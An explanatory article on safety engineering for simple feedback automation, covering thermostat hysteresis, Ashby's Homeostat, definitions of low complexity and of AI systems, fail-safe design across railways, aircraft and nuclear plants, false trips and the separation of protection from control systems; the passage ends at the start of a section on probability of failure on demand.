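# Safety of Simple Automation: Feedback Devices, Fail-Safe Design and Human Override

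## What simple feedback automation is

Simple automation is equipment that acts on its surroundings by following fixed rules, without reasoning. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room gets cold. A limit switch cuts the power to a motor when the part the motor drives reaches the end of its travel and presses the switch. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens or closes. Engineers have built whole control systems from relays for lifts, railway signals and factory lines. Many of these devices now contain a small computer, but it often does no more than the relays did.

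Such equipment can scald, crush or burn people, and engineers have developed firm rules for keeping it safe. They choose a harmless state for the equipment to enter when something breaks, add a separate device to prevent the worst outcomes, check the control rules case by case, and give a person some way to intervene. These rules were developed for devices whose responses an engineer could write down in advance. Some newer controllers adjust themselves, and others learn their behaviour from data. Whether the old rules still work for them depends a good deal on what "simple" means.

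### A heated water tank

A feedback device, or homeostat, measures a quantity and acts to bring it back towards a chosen value. One example is a thermostat and electric heater in a tank of water. The *sensor* measures the water temperature. The *controller* compares the reading with the *setpoint*, the value or range that the device has to hold, here 58 to 62 °C. The *actuator*, the part that does something physical, is the heater with its switch. The heater warms the water and the sensor measures the new temperature, so the effect of each action becomes part of the controller's next input. This loop is *feedback*. It is *negative* feedback because the response opposes the deviation: the heater turns on when the water is too cold and off when it is too hot.

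The whole of the controller's logic fits in two rows.

| State | Heater | Rule for leaving the state |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | On | Go to Idle when the temperature rises above 62 °C |
| Idle | Off | Go to Heating when the temperature falls below 58 °C |

This type of controller, with a fixed list of states and fixed rules for moving between them, is called a *finite-state controller*. At 60 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the water crossed last, so the controller stores that one piece of information.

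The gap between the thresholds may look like slack, but without it the heater would switch far too often. Suppose that the heater warms the water by 1 °C a minute and that the idle tank loses 0.2 °C a minute. Crossing the 4 °C gap then takes 4 minutes on the way up and 20 on the way down, and the heater starts once every 24 minutes. For a gap *G*, a heating rate *h* and a cooling rate *c*, one full cycle lasts

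*G*/*h* + *G*/*c*.

With a gap of 0.1 °C, the cycle shrinks to 36 seconds, or a hundred starts an hour. With a single threshold at 60 °C, the gap is zero and the formula gives a cycle time of zero. In practice, the smallest fluctuation in the water or the reading would switch the heater, and the switch contacts would chatter until they wore out. Engineers call the two-threshold arrangement hysteresis. Its drawback is that the temperature varies over four degrees.

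Two things can go wrong here even when the controller follows its table perfectly. If an electrician connects the heater switch the wrong way round, hot water turns the heater on, which makes the water hotter. The feedback is now positive, and the temperature keeps rising. The sensor may also come loose and hang in the air of a cool room, where it reads 20 °C. The controller responds only to this reading, so it stays in Heating and the water boils.

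### Ashby's Homeostat

The thermostat cannot correct crossed wires, because its connections never change. In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House Hospital near Gloucester, completed the Homeostat, a machine whose connections could change. He explained its construction in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

The machine has four units, each with a pivoted magnet that can swing to either side of a central position. The aim is to hold the angles of the four magnets steady. Each unit sends a current proportional to its magnet's deviation to the other three units and back to itself, and coils in the receiving unit turn the current into a push on its magnet. Each of the sixteen connections has one component that sets the direction of the push and another that sets its strength, which makes thirty-two settings in all. Depending on the settings, the pushes either return a nudged magnet to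 the centre or reinforce each other, so that the magnets swing outwards faster and faster.

So far this is an elaborate thermostat that somebody has to tune by hand. Ashby then let the machine change its own settings. He gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, and he took the component values at those positions from a published table of random numbers, so he had designed none of them to work. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. The machine then runs as follows:

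1. The magnets move under one another's pushes. While they all stay well within their limits, the switches stay where they are.
2. When a magnet reaches a limit, about 45° from the centre, its unit's output current becomes large enough to close a relay.
3. The closed relay makes that unit's stepping switch move on, one position at a time, and each new position changes the connections.
4. If the new connections still hold the magnet beyond the limit, the relay stays closed and the switch keeps moving.
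5. If the new connections bring the magnet back, the relay opens, the switch stops, and the machine keeps the settings it has reached.

Ashby called a system of this kind *ultrastable*. He tested it with a single unit that fed back into itself. When he reversed the polarity of its connection, the magnet swung away from the centre, the switch moved on one position, and the magnet returned. He reversed the polarity again, and three positions failed before a fourth worked. The second reversal had restored the original connection, but the machine keeps no record of settings that worked before, so the switch moved forward until it reached another that did.

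In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, a change nobody had thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches moved, and the machine settled again. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable once more because its new settings depended on the fibre. This second result is more worrying for a safety engineer, because a device that adapts to a fault may hide it and then misbehave when somebody repairs it.

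Ashby used the automatic pilot as an illustration. If an ordinary one is connected to the ailerons in reverse, it keeps increasing every roll instead of levelling the aircraft. A Homeostat would do the same only until the roll reached a set limit, and would then change settings until it found some that levelled the aircraft. Ashby concluded that an ultrastable pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random", but this overstates its safety, because the aircraft has to roll dangerously far before anything changes. A water heater with crossed wires that worked this way would likewise have to overheat the water before it changed settings. When writing about animals, Ashby did require that the limits that trigger a change lie inside the limits compatible with life. Each further bad setting also prolongs the danger, and a random search needs ten attempts on average if one setting in ten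 is stable, or a million if one in a million is.

Even so, the machine adapts without a model of the world. It contains no description of the magnets or the fibre and works out nothing in advance. This is compatible with a later theorem about regulators and models. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proved, under stated assumptions, that a regulator that is both as effective and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with whatever it regulates, meaning that the two correspond in structure. The Homeostat is far from as effective as possible, since it corrects its settings only after a magnet has swung a long way out. The theorem also requires only correspondence, not that the regulator use its model to predict anything. The settings found with the fibre in place could be said to correspond to the fibre, but the machine found them by trial.

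### Four tests for "non-intelligent"

People would readily call the tank thermostat non-intelligent but might hesitate over the Homeostat. Four criteria make this intuition more exact. A non-intelligent device follows rules that stay fixed throughout its use, has states that could all be listed, does not predict the consequences of its actions, and does not learn, meaning that past experience does not change how it responds. The tank thermostat meets all four.

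Engineers and lawmakers have drawn similar distinctions for different purposes. The engineers' distinction comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) general standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment. According to Omron's *What Is A Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related System?*, which reproduces IEC material, a safety-related system is "low complexity" if the failure modes of each individual component are well defined and the system's behaviour under fault conditions can be completely determined. The example is a set of limit switches that cut the power to an electric motor through contactors (heavy-duty relays). If dependable field experience also exists, a user of the standard may justify skipping some of its requirements, although Omron's *How Does IEC 61508 Apply To Low Complexity E/E/PE Safety-Related Systems?* describes the conditions for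 this as very restrictive.

Both conditions concern what happens when parts break, and neither mentions rules, prediction or learning. The four tests don't cover broken parts, so a device can pass them and still not meet the definition. If a manufacturer replaces the tank's relay with a microprocessor that runs the same two-row table, the logic is as simple as before, but the microprocessor can fail in many more ways. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the definitions part of the standard, gives programmable electronic systems as its example of relatively complex systems. A 2025 IEC draft of the next edition adds definitions for classes of artificial intelligence (AI) software.

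The European Union's AI Act covers only what it defines as an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that definition. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025 and issued the final text that July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to update them with experience. They break the definition into seven elements and treat one, the capacity to infer how to generate outputs, as indispensable. A system can have this capacity through machine learning or by drawing conclusions from encoded knowledge. The definition excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

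The legal line resembles the test of fixed rules, but the two differ in both directions. The European Commission counts an early medical expert system as AI because it draws conclusions from rules that specialists wrote down, even though those rules are fixed. It does not count a traditional chess program, because the program applies a predefined search method and learns nothing from data. But such a program clearly fails the third test, since it works out the consequences of every move it considers. The legal line is also a poor measure of danger, as the Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act.

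### Hard cases

The table compares the tank thermostat with four devices that are harder to classify. The last two columns apply the IEC's definition and the Commission's guidelines. Several entries are judgements and could change if the device were designed differently.

| Device | Fixed rules | Enumerable states | No prediction | No learning | Low complexity? | AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
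| Tank thermostat with relay | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | No |
| Lift controller with microprocessor | Pass | Pass | Usually passes | Pass | No | No |
| Homeostat | Pass | Switches only | Pass | Disputable | Unlikely | Probably not |
| Thermostat that learns habits | Disputable | In principle | Fail | Fail | No | Depends on method |
| Neural network with frozen weights | Pass | In principle | Depends on task | Pass, in use | No | Usually |

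A lift shows how quickly the number of states can grow, even when they can all be listed. A lift serving six floors has 6 positions, 2 door conditions and 3 conditions of travel (up, down, stopped). Six buttons in the car, each lit or unlit, give 2⁶ combinations, and ten call buttons on the landings give 2¹⁰. The product is 2,359,296 states, too many to check by hand, though a computer can run through them quickly. A designer still writes the rules, such as never moving with the doors open, for stated reasons. A controller for several lifts also makes a modest prediction when it estimates which car will reach a caller first. This makes the lifts no harder to keep safe as long as the rule about the doors comes first.

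Whether the Homeostat learns depends on where the observer draws its boundary. In *The Thinking Machine*, a January 1949 article in Time, Ashby contrasted his invention with calculating machines that merely take orders. Yet the rule that a switch moves while its magnet is beyond the limit never changes. Ashby addressed this puzzle in *Design for a Brain*. Someone who watches only the four magnets sees behaviour that changes, apparently of its own accord, while someone who also watches the four switch positions sees eight variables that together determine everything the machine does next. The Commission's guidelines do not settle the question, because they list trial and error among the classical techniques that fall outside the definition but also describe it as the way reinforcement learning, a form of AI, improves its strategy.

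A thermostat that learns a household's habits fails the last two tests, because it uses past behaviour to estimate when people will want heat. The first test is harder to apply, because the rule for updating those estimates may be fixed while the resulting switching times change from week to week. The thermostat's legal status depends on its method. The Commission excludes from the definition a system that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, but includes one that estimates energy consumption by finding complex correlations among meter readings, weather forecasts and consumers' behaviour. Two thermostats with the same buttons could therefore be classified differently. A safety engineer would care more about how hot either one can make the water than about its classification.

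The frozen neural network is the most awkward of the four. A neural network computes its output from its input using many numerical weights, which training adjusts. Once the developers freeze the weights, the network no longer learns, and its rules are as fixed as the tank's table. The digital hardware that runs it has a finite number of states. If its task is only to turn a heater on or off, it need not predict anything either, so it can pass all four tests, even though this type of device worries safety engineers most. The Commission still usually counts it as an AI system, because learning in use is optional under the definition and the inference took place during training.

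### Intelligence or analysability

This result suggests that the tests check the wrong property. Suppose someone trains a small network to control the tank. Its input is a 12-bit temperature reading and one bit for whether the heater is on, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, possible inputs. An engineer can run the network on all of them and compare its outputs with the two-row table. If they match, nobody needs to understand the weights. The hardware still needs its own analysis, as it would with any other program.

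A trained network that reads ten 16-bit sensors has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. A computer checking a billion of them a second would need more than 10³¹ years. A hand-written controller with the same sensors has just as many inputs, but its rules sort them into a few regions, such as every reading above 62 °C, and an engineer can reason about each region as a whole. Training generally doesn't produce labelled regions, or stated reasons that an engineer could use to reason about untested cases.

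So one learned controller is easy to analyse, while another that is not obviously more intelligent is very hard to analyse. The Homeostat is also hard to analyse, though few people today would call it intelligent. Its behaviour after a fault depends on which of 390,625 combinations it was resting in and which it happens to find next. Safety engineering seems to depend on analysability, and lack of intelligence has mostly served as a rough sign of it. The IEC already defines low complexity in terms of analysability. In the 1997 draft of the same document, it also remarked that fail-safe design, in which foreseen failures lead to a harmless condition, may be of value when failure modes are well defined and complexity is relatively low.

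Learning and prediction still matter on this view, because either can invalidate an analysis. A controller that learns in use may no longer behave as it did when an engineer checked it. One that computes consequences may choose an action that the analysis did not include. Analysability is also a matter of degree and depends on the tools available. An engineer with pencil and paper could not have checked two million lift states.

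The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. The thermostat in his example turns the heat off one degree above the chosen temperature and on one degree below it, so it works like the tank but with a narrower gap. He allowed it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that the claim was partly a provocation, and he called such ascriptions "unnecessary for the study of thermostats".

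A safety analysis doesn't need mental terms such as "believes" either. McCarthy described a fault in his own house, where the upstairs rooms had become too hot. He wondered whether a thermostat mistakenly "believed" that something was too cold, but a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. These terms distinguish two kinds of fault, but "sensor reads low" and "valve stuck open" distinguish them just as well and identify parts that an engineer can test. McCarthy thought that talk of beliefs is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. If beliefs are the best available description of a controller, its engineer therefore no longer has the complete account of its faults that the low-complexity definition requires.

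## Fail-safe design and the safe state

A broken wire can leave the water in the heated tank cold or boil it, depending on how the designer arranged the relay. If the relay needs current to hold its contacts closed, the break opens the contacts and the heater goes off. If it needs current to open them, the same break leaves the heater on. The first arrangement is *fail-safe*, meaning that foreseen failures lead to the *safe state*. The safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or tolerable, which for the tank means that the heater is off.

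Railway signal engineers knew the term "fail-safe" long before it had an agreed definition. Hadaway (1967), a London Transport engineer, wrote in *Fail Safe* that he knew of no generally accepted definition and proposed his own: a quality of signalling equipment, and of the system around it, that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic". He thought nobody could measure this quality absolutely, and he complained that sales literature used the label too generously. IEEE 7009, a recent standard, applies the term to autonomous systems.

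The term "fail-safe" overstates what the design achieves. Parts of a fail-safe device still fail, and only the failures that someone foresaw lead to the safe state. Engineers look for possible failures with a *failure mode and effects analysis*, which lists every way each part can fail and what happens as a result. A short one for the tank, with the relay arranged the safe way, might look like this:

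| Failure | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply fails | Relay contacts open | Water cools |
| Relay coil burns out | Relay contacts open | Water cools |
| Relay contacts weld together | Heater stays on | Water boils |
| Sensor wire breaks | Controller may read extreme cold | Water boils |
| Sensor hangs in the air | Controller reads 20 °C | Water boils |

A broken sensor wire is dangerous with a common type of sensor whose electrical resistance rises as it cools, because the wire's almost infinite resistance registers as a very cold tank. The controller should therefore open the relay whenever the reading is impossible, for example below 0 °C or above 110 °C. Hadaway reported that British signal relays guarded against welding by pairing a carbon contact with one that was generally silver, because a fault current can fuse two metal contacts. The range check can't detect a sensor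 in the air, since 20 °C is a plausible reading, so the tank needs a second device to catch that fault.

### Letting the loss of energy stop the hazard

Most fail-safe devices need energy to keep the hazardous activity going, and a spring or weight stops the activity when the energy is cut off. Engineers call this *de-energise to trip*, where a *trip* is the action that forces the safe state. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), includes it among the basic safety principles for machines. The advantage of this design is that a blown fuse, a dead battery, a burnt-out coil and a cut cable all trip the device, so the designer does not have to handle each fault separately.

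The return force needs the same scrutiny as the supply. Hadaway compared two old railway signals, each with a pivoted arm that gravity returned to "danger". In one, the arm rose for "clear" and fell back under its own weight. In the other, the arm dropped for "clear", and a counterweight had to lift it back through a connecting rod. A broken rod disabled the return only in the second signal.

The automatic air brake applies the principle to a whole train.

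1. A compressor on the locomotive fills a pipe that runs the length of the train.
2. Air from the pipe also fills a small reservoir on each vehicle. While the pressure in the pipe stays up, a valve on the vehicle keeps the brakes off.
3. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe. The valve on each vehicle responds to the falling pressure by sending air from the reservoir to the brake cylinder, which presses the brakes on.
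4. If a hose bursts or the train comes apart, air escapes from the pipe and the brakes go on in the same way, on both halves of the train.

In the earlier "straight" air brake, the driver sent air down the pipe to apply the brakes, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. The automatic brake can still fail because its force comes from stored air, which leaks away over time, so a parked train also needs handbrakes. If somebody closes a valve in the pipe between two carriages, the carriages behind the valve keep their pressure and do not brake when the driver lets the air out. Lorries avoid the leakage problem by using springs to apply their parking brakes and air to keep them released.

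The railway track circuit detects trains. A power source at one end of a stretch of track sends a current along one rail, through a relay at the far end and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay in the position that allows a green signal. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and give the current an easier path, so the relay drops and the signal turns red. A snapped wire or a dead battery also drops the relay. A red signal therefore means that a train is there or something has broken, and the driver stops in either case.

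Rust or dirt on the rails can defeat this arrangement, because the wheels may not make good electrical contact and the relay then stays up with a train on the track. Hadaway listed remedies including regular cleaning, a deposit of stainless steel on the rails and scheduled train movements over little-used track. None of these follows from the fail-safe principle, and several depend on people remembering to carry them out.

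Hadaway also drew a signal circuit designed only to save power. The track relays carry current only when a train is present, and the signal relay only when the signal should be red. The circuit works until a wire breaks, and then it shows a false green. Hadaway noted one advantage over the conventional circuit: if a stray current leaks in from a neighbouring circuit, the power-saving signal turns red, whereas the conventional one may turn green. Railways accept this risk because broken wires and lost power supplies are much more common than stray currents. They guard against stray currents with measures such as an earthed lead sheath around the cable, so that a damaged live wire blows a fuse. Fail-safe design here therefore depends on a judgement about which failures are likely.

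The third device is a spring-closed fuel valve, used if a gas burner heats the tank instead of an electric element. A current through a coil holds the valve open against a spring, and if the current stops for any reason, the spring pushes the valve shut. Many burners also have a sensor in a small pilot flame that turns the flame's heat into a weak current, which holds a safety valve open. If the flame goes out, the sensor cools, the current fades and the valve closes before much unburnt gas can escape.

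A valve that has stood open for months may have stuck, though, and nobody would notice until it had to close. Engineers call such a fault *latent*. If equipment is designed to stop when it loses power, a broken wire is obvious at once, but only a test will reveal a seized valve or a weak spring before the valve has to close.

### Related terms

Several other terms sound like "fail-safe" but describe different behaviour.

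| Term | What happens after a failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The equipment goes to the safe state | Fuel valve that a spring closes |
| Inherently safe | The particular hazard cannot arise | Heater too weak to boil the tank |
| Fail-secure | Access stays blocked | Strongroom lock that stays locked in a power cut |
| Fail-passive | The function stops without a disturbance | Autopilot that disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim |
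| Fail-operational | The function continues | Automatic landing system with three channels, two of which outvote a faulty third |

The weak heater is inherently safer, but it heats the water much more slowly. At 60 °C the tank loses 0.2 °C a minute with the original heater off and gains 1 °C a minute with it on, so the heater itself adds 1.2 °C a minute. A heater with a fifth of the power would add 0.24 °C a minute. If the room is at 20 °C and heat loss is proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the room, the losses would cancel this at 68 °C, which is 48 °C above the room. The weak heater therefore could not boil the tank even if it stayed on indefinitely, whatever the relay and the sensor did. But it would take nearly seven hours to bring cold water up to 62 °C, compared with about forty minutes for the original heater, and water at 68 °C can still scald.

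Fail-passive equipment is easy to mistake for fail-safe equipment. An autopilot that disconnects smoothly causes no immediate harm, but the aircraft is safe only if a pilot takes over.

### What fail-safe design assumes

The case for letting equipment stop when it fails rests on four premises:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The equipment can reach it in time.
3. The failure itself takes the equipment there.
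4. Staying there is tolerable.

The electric tank satisfies these conditions rather well. With the heater off, the water cannot boil. A stuck heater would take about forty minutes to bring the water from 62 °C to boiling, while a relay opens in a fraction of a second. A power failure or broken relay wire opens the relay automatically. Even here, the safe state is tolerable only for a while, because *Legionella* bacteria can grow in the lukewarm water of a tank left off for weeks.

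Machines can also be difficult to keep in the safe state. A saw that stops in a power cut can injure someone clearing the blade if it restarts when the power returns. The ISO draft therefore includes protection against unexpected start-up among its basic principles. Stored energy can also set a machine moving, according to the draft. A safe design often keeps the machine off until a person deliberately restarts it.

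People may disagree about the safe state of an electrically locked fire door. For someone escaping a fire, the door should unlock when the power fails, and an electromagnetic lock does this because it holds only while current flows. The door should also be shut to keep smoke back, so the safe state is "shut but unlocked", which is easy to reach. In a pharmacy or a prison, however, an unlocked door is itself a hazard, and a burglar could create it by cutting the power. Designers can often resolve this conflict with a mechanical handle that always opens the door from the inside while the outside stays locked. This works for a pharmacy but not for a prison, where the lock has to hold the same people who must escape a fire, so staff with keys have to be close by.

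Switching off a lung ventilator is dangerous because a patient who cannot breathe unaided may suffer brain damage within minutes. Under the ISO draft, the de-energisation principle does not apply where the loss of energy itself creates a hazard. The draft's example is a clamp that drops a workpiece, but the same reasoning applies to a ventilator. The safe state is someone ventilating the patient by hand with a squeezable bag, and reaching it requires a person. Designers therefore add a battery to keep the machine running and an alarm to bring a nurse. Many ventilators also have a fail-safe valve that opens to the room's air if the machine fails, though it helps only patients who can still breathe in.

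### Aircraft: safe only on the ground

A parked aircraft with its engines off is in a safe state. An airliner over an ocean may be hours from reaching that state, and a flight control failure will not put it there. The designer therefore has to use fail-operational equipment, which keeps the essential functions working after a failure until the aircraft has landed.

Aviation authorities nevertheless call their approach fail-safe. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, explains the term. Designers must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and such a failure must not be catastrophic, meaning that it must not result in multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Designers should also consider further failures on the same flight,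 including latent ones. The circular is guidance, and manufacturers may show in other ways that they meet the underlying rule.

It lists eleven techniques and warns that one alone is seldom adequate. Backup systems keep a function going, and separation prevents one failure from causing another. Other techniques give the crew warnings and procedures, leave safety margins, or allow for foreseeable mistakes in design and maintenance. A railway engineer would call most of the list fault tolerance. Only two techniques, which limit the effects of a failure or direct them along a planned path, are close to what Hadaway had in mind.

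Railway and aviation design both assume that any part can fail. Under the FAA's wording, a manufacturer cannot defend a design by saying that a single vital bolt almost never breaks. After a failure, however, the train stops, while the aircraft keeps flying with what still works. Hadaway warned that equipment that would improve safety in air control might reduce it on a railway. An engineer who moves a "fail-safe" component from one industry to the other therefore needs to check whether its failure stops the system or lets it keep running.

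### Reactors: stopping and cooling

A nuclear reactor needs both kinds of design. The system that stops the chain reaction can be fail-safe. In many reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core, and if the power fails, the rods drop in and stop the reaction within seconds. But the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, initially at several per cent of full power. Cooling must continue for days, so it is dangerous for the cooling pumps to stop.

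US regulations treat the two tasks separately. General Design Criterion 23 covers the protection system, which senses trouble and starts the shutdown. This system must fail into a safe state, or into one "demonstrated to be acceptable on some other defined basis", under conditions such as disconnection, loss of electricity or compressed air, and exposure to fire, steam or water. The current text in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, keeps the wording that the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* introduced in 1971.

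The second option exists because some protective actions can cause harm when they happen by mistake. Suddenly injecting cold emergency water, for example, can strain a reactor that was running normally. Where neither acting nor failing to act is plainly safe, the criterion lets the designer choose one, but the designer must justify the choice.

Criteria 34, 35 and 44, which cover heat removal, require continued operation. Each cooling system must be able to do its job if either the outside power supply or the plant's own supply is lost, even with one further failure. These three criteria do not cover the loss of both supplies at once, but a separate US rule covers the loss of all alternating current.

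Both supplies failed at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. According to the *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* by TEPCO, the plant's operator, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake and emergency diesel generators replaced the lost outside power, as designed. The tsunami then flooded many of the power panels and stopped every generator except those of Unit 6. Units 1 to 3 also lost their direct-current supply, and their remaining cooling functions shut down one after another.

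Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling device that needs no pump. Steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and flows back by natural circulation. According to the American Nuclear Society, such a tank holds enough water for about eight hours before somebody has to refill it. The pipes carry reactor steam out through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, so they have isolation valves to shut them off if they burst. The loss of power caused these valves to close. Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems reported that TEPCO concluded two of the valves had not shut fully, because the water level in one condenser tank had fallen from its normal 80% to 65%. In either case, the closing valves cut off most of the cooling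 when the reactor needed it. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation.

The valves closed as their designers intended, which would have been right if a pipe had burst but was wrong with the pipes intact and every other means of cooling failing. US Criteria 55 and 56, which did not govern the Japanese plant, require automatic isolation valves to take "the position that provides greater safety" when they lose power. The designer has to choose that position years in advance, and a valve without power cannot detect which emergency is happening. Fail-safe design works best where the same state is safer in every emergency that could plausibly cause the failure, which is true of the tank's heater and of a railway signal but was not true of the condenser valves.

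### False trips

A *false trip* occurs when protective equipment forces the safe state although there is no hazard. De-energising to trip makes false trips more common, because every broken wire stops the equipment. In the conventional signal circuit that Hadaway described, an open circuit at any fuse, at the lever contact or at any of three relay contacts turns the signal red. Each added safeguard of this type is another part that can fail and delay traffic.

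Fail-safe stops lose time, and if they happen often enough they may also add risk, even when each stop is safe in itself. When a track circuit fails and a signal stays red, trains cannot wait indefinitely, so staff eventually authorise drivers to pass it at low speed. Until the circuit is repaired, safety depends on people following a procedure, which is what the signal was meant to avoid. Shutting down and restarting a chemical plant can also be more hazardous than running it steadily.

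False trips also lead people to distrust the protection. Suppose a cut-out on the tank trips falsely once a month and the water really overheats once in ten years. There are then 120 false trips for every real one, so an operator who assumes the latest trip is false will be right more than 99% of the time. Fitting a wire across the cut-out stops the interruptions, and nothing bad happens for years, but the tank is unprotected when the water does overheat. Even a careful operator might do this, because each month's experience supports the view that the cut-out is a nuisance.

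Intermittent faults are especially harmful. Hadaway observed that a fault which disappears before anyone can trace it encourages maintenance staff to think it has cleared itself and is not worth pursuing. He preferred a fault that blows a fuse, even if it delays trains, because somebody has to repair it at once.

Designers can reduce false trips, but usually by giving up some protection. If the tank's cut-out acts at 64 °C, a sensor that reads slightly more than 2 °C too high will trip it during normal heating. A limit of 80 °C would almost never cause a false trip, but it would let the water get hot enough to scald someone almost instantly. A short delay before the trip filters out brief electrical disturbances but uses up some of the time available for stopping a real accident.

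Some bypassing is legitimate, because a technician may have to disable a cut-out to test it. The danger is that the cut-out stays disabled afterwards. A designer can make the bypass itself fail-safe by using a switch that someone has to hold down, or a powered timer whose relay restores the protection when the time runs out or the power fails.

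## Separating protection from control

The tank needs a second device in case the thermostat's sensor comes loose. This device must take its own measurement and be able to switch off the heater without the thermostat. Engineers call it a *protection system*, meaning equipment that is separate from the ordinary controller and is there to bring about the safe state. The thermostat regulates the temperature all day, while the protection system acts only when the water gets close to a dangerous temperature.

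### Three layers on the tank

Suppose that the tank is sealed and takes its water from the mains. Under pressure, the water can rise well above 100 °C without boiling. If the tank then splits, some of the water turns to steam at once and the tank can explode. Three devices help to prevent this:

1. The thermostat keeps the water between 58 and 62 °C.
2. A high-temperature cut-out has its own sensor and its own contacts, in series with the thermostat's relay. At 80 °C the contacts open, and they stay open until somebody resets them.
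3. A pressure and temperature relief valve has a spring that holds it shut. Excess pressure pushes it open, and so does a heat-sensitive element that expands at about 95 °C. Hot water then runs to a drain and cold water replaces it.

The layers protect against different failures. If the heater stuck on, the water would pass 80 °C about 19 minutes after the thermostat should have switched it off, and 95 °C about 17 minutes later.

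| Failure | First layer to act |
|---|---|
| Thermostat's sensor hangs in the air | Cut-out |
| Thermostat's relay contacts weld together | Cut-out |
| A short circuit welds the contacts of both thermostat and cut-out | Relief valve |
| Mains pressure rises too far while the water is at 60 °C | Relief valve |
| Thermostat sticks on after limescale has disabled the cut-out's sensor and the relief valve | None |

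The cut-out catches the first two failures only because it shares neither a sensor nor contacts with the thermostat. A manufacturer could save money by adding an 80 °C limit to the thermostat's own program instead, but this limit would fail in both cases. The manual reset also matters, because a cut-out that closed again whenever the water cooled would act as a second thermostat with a higher setting, and the household might never learn that the first one had failed.

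The relief valve needs no electricity, so electrical faults cannot disable it. But it is a crude last resort, because it leaves the heater on and lets the water get hot enough to scald.

One drawback of separation is that a cut-out may go ten years without operating, so its faults stay hidden until somebody tests it, whereas people soon notice a broken thermostat.

### The rule in nuclear and process plants

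US nuclear regulations require protection systems to be separate from control systems. Under General Design Criterion 24, if any single part of the control system fails, what remains must be "a system satisfying all reliability, redundancy, and independence requirements" of the protection system. The same applies if any single protection part that the control system also uses fails or is removed for maintenance. The criterion also limits connections between the two systems. The quoted wording is the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules.

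This allows some sharing but makes it expensive. Suppose a reactor has three temperature sensors and shuts down when any two read high, and the control system also uses one of them. If that sensor fails and reads low, the control system may raise the reactor's power to correct a drop in temperature that never happened. The protection system then has only two working sensors, and both must read high to shut the reactor down. Criterion 21 requires that no single failure disable protection, but one more sensor failure could now do so. The designer has to add a fourth sensor or give the control system one of its own.

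Another US rule applies the same idea within protection itself, in case the system that shuts down the reactor fails. According to *Appendix 7.1-A* (2007), part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for reviewing reactor designs, each pressurised water reactor must have other equipment that starts the emergency water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment must differ in design from the shutdown system and be independent of it from the sensor's output onwards, so the two may still share a sensor. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes similar backups as particularly relevant where the main protection is programmable, and notes that countries disagree about whether the backup may be programmable too.

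The requirement also depends on the size of the hazard. Research reactors and other non-power facilities are usually much smaller than power reactors, and according to NRC guidance, most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separate protection.

IEC 61511 is the counterpart for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites. Its first edition, IEC (2003), calls the ordinary controller the basic process control system and the protection system the safety instrumented system. Designers must make the controller separate and independent enough not to compromise the protection, unless they also build the controller to the safety standard. If the failure of a sensor or valve would both upset the process and disable the protection against that upset, the two systems may share that device only after an analysis has confirmed that the overall risk is acceptable.

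IEC also lets a designer count an ordinary controller as one protection layer, but the designer may not claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of ten or more. A plant can therefore use a complicated controller that nobody has analysed to the safety standard, as long as the safety argument hardly depends on it. Engineers can then concentrate on a small device that they are able to analyse, which is an important benefit of separation.

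The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, gives five reasons for separation: less analysis, fewer shared failures, freedom to change the controller, easier validation of the protection and better security. Freedom to change the controller matters in practice because plants change their controllers much more often than their protection systems. If both run on one processor, each routine change to the controller could affect the protection.

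Manufacturers sell everything from "air-gapped" systems, which share no hardware or network, to "common" ones, in which a single logic unit handles both protection and control. The trade magazine Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* says that combining the two makes simulation easier and means the plant needs fewer kinds of spare part and fewer trained staff. It also warns that one software bug could affect separate logic units, and that a programmer could accidentally change a protection setting. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a summary of a textbook chapter on combined designs, reports that the detailed analysis needed to justify such a design usually leads to complete separation.

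### Calculating how well protection works

A *safety function* is an action that brings about or maintains the safe state for a specific hazard, such as disconnecting a heater when the water reaches 80 °C. A *demand* is an occasion on which the function has to act. The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the function does not act when a demand occurs. It covers the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the contacts, so even an excellent sensor cannot prevent a failure caused by welded contacts.

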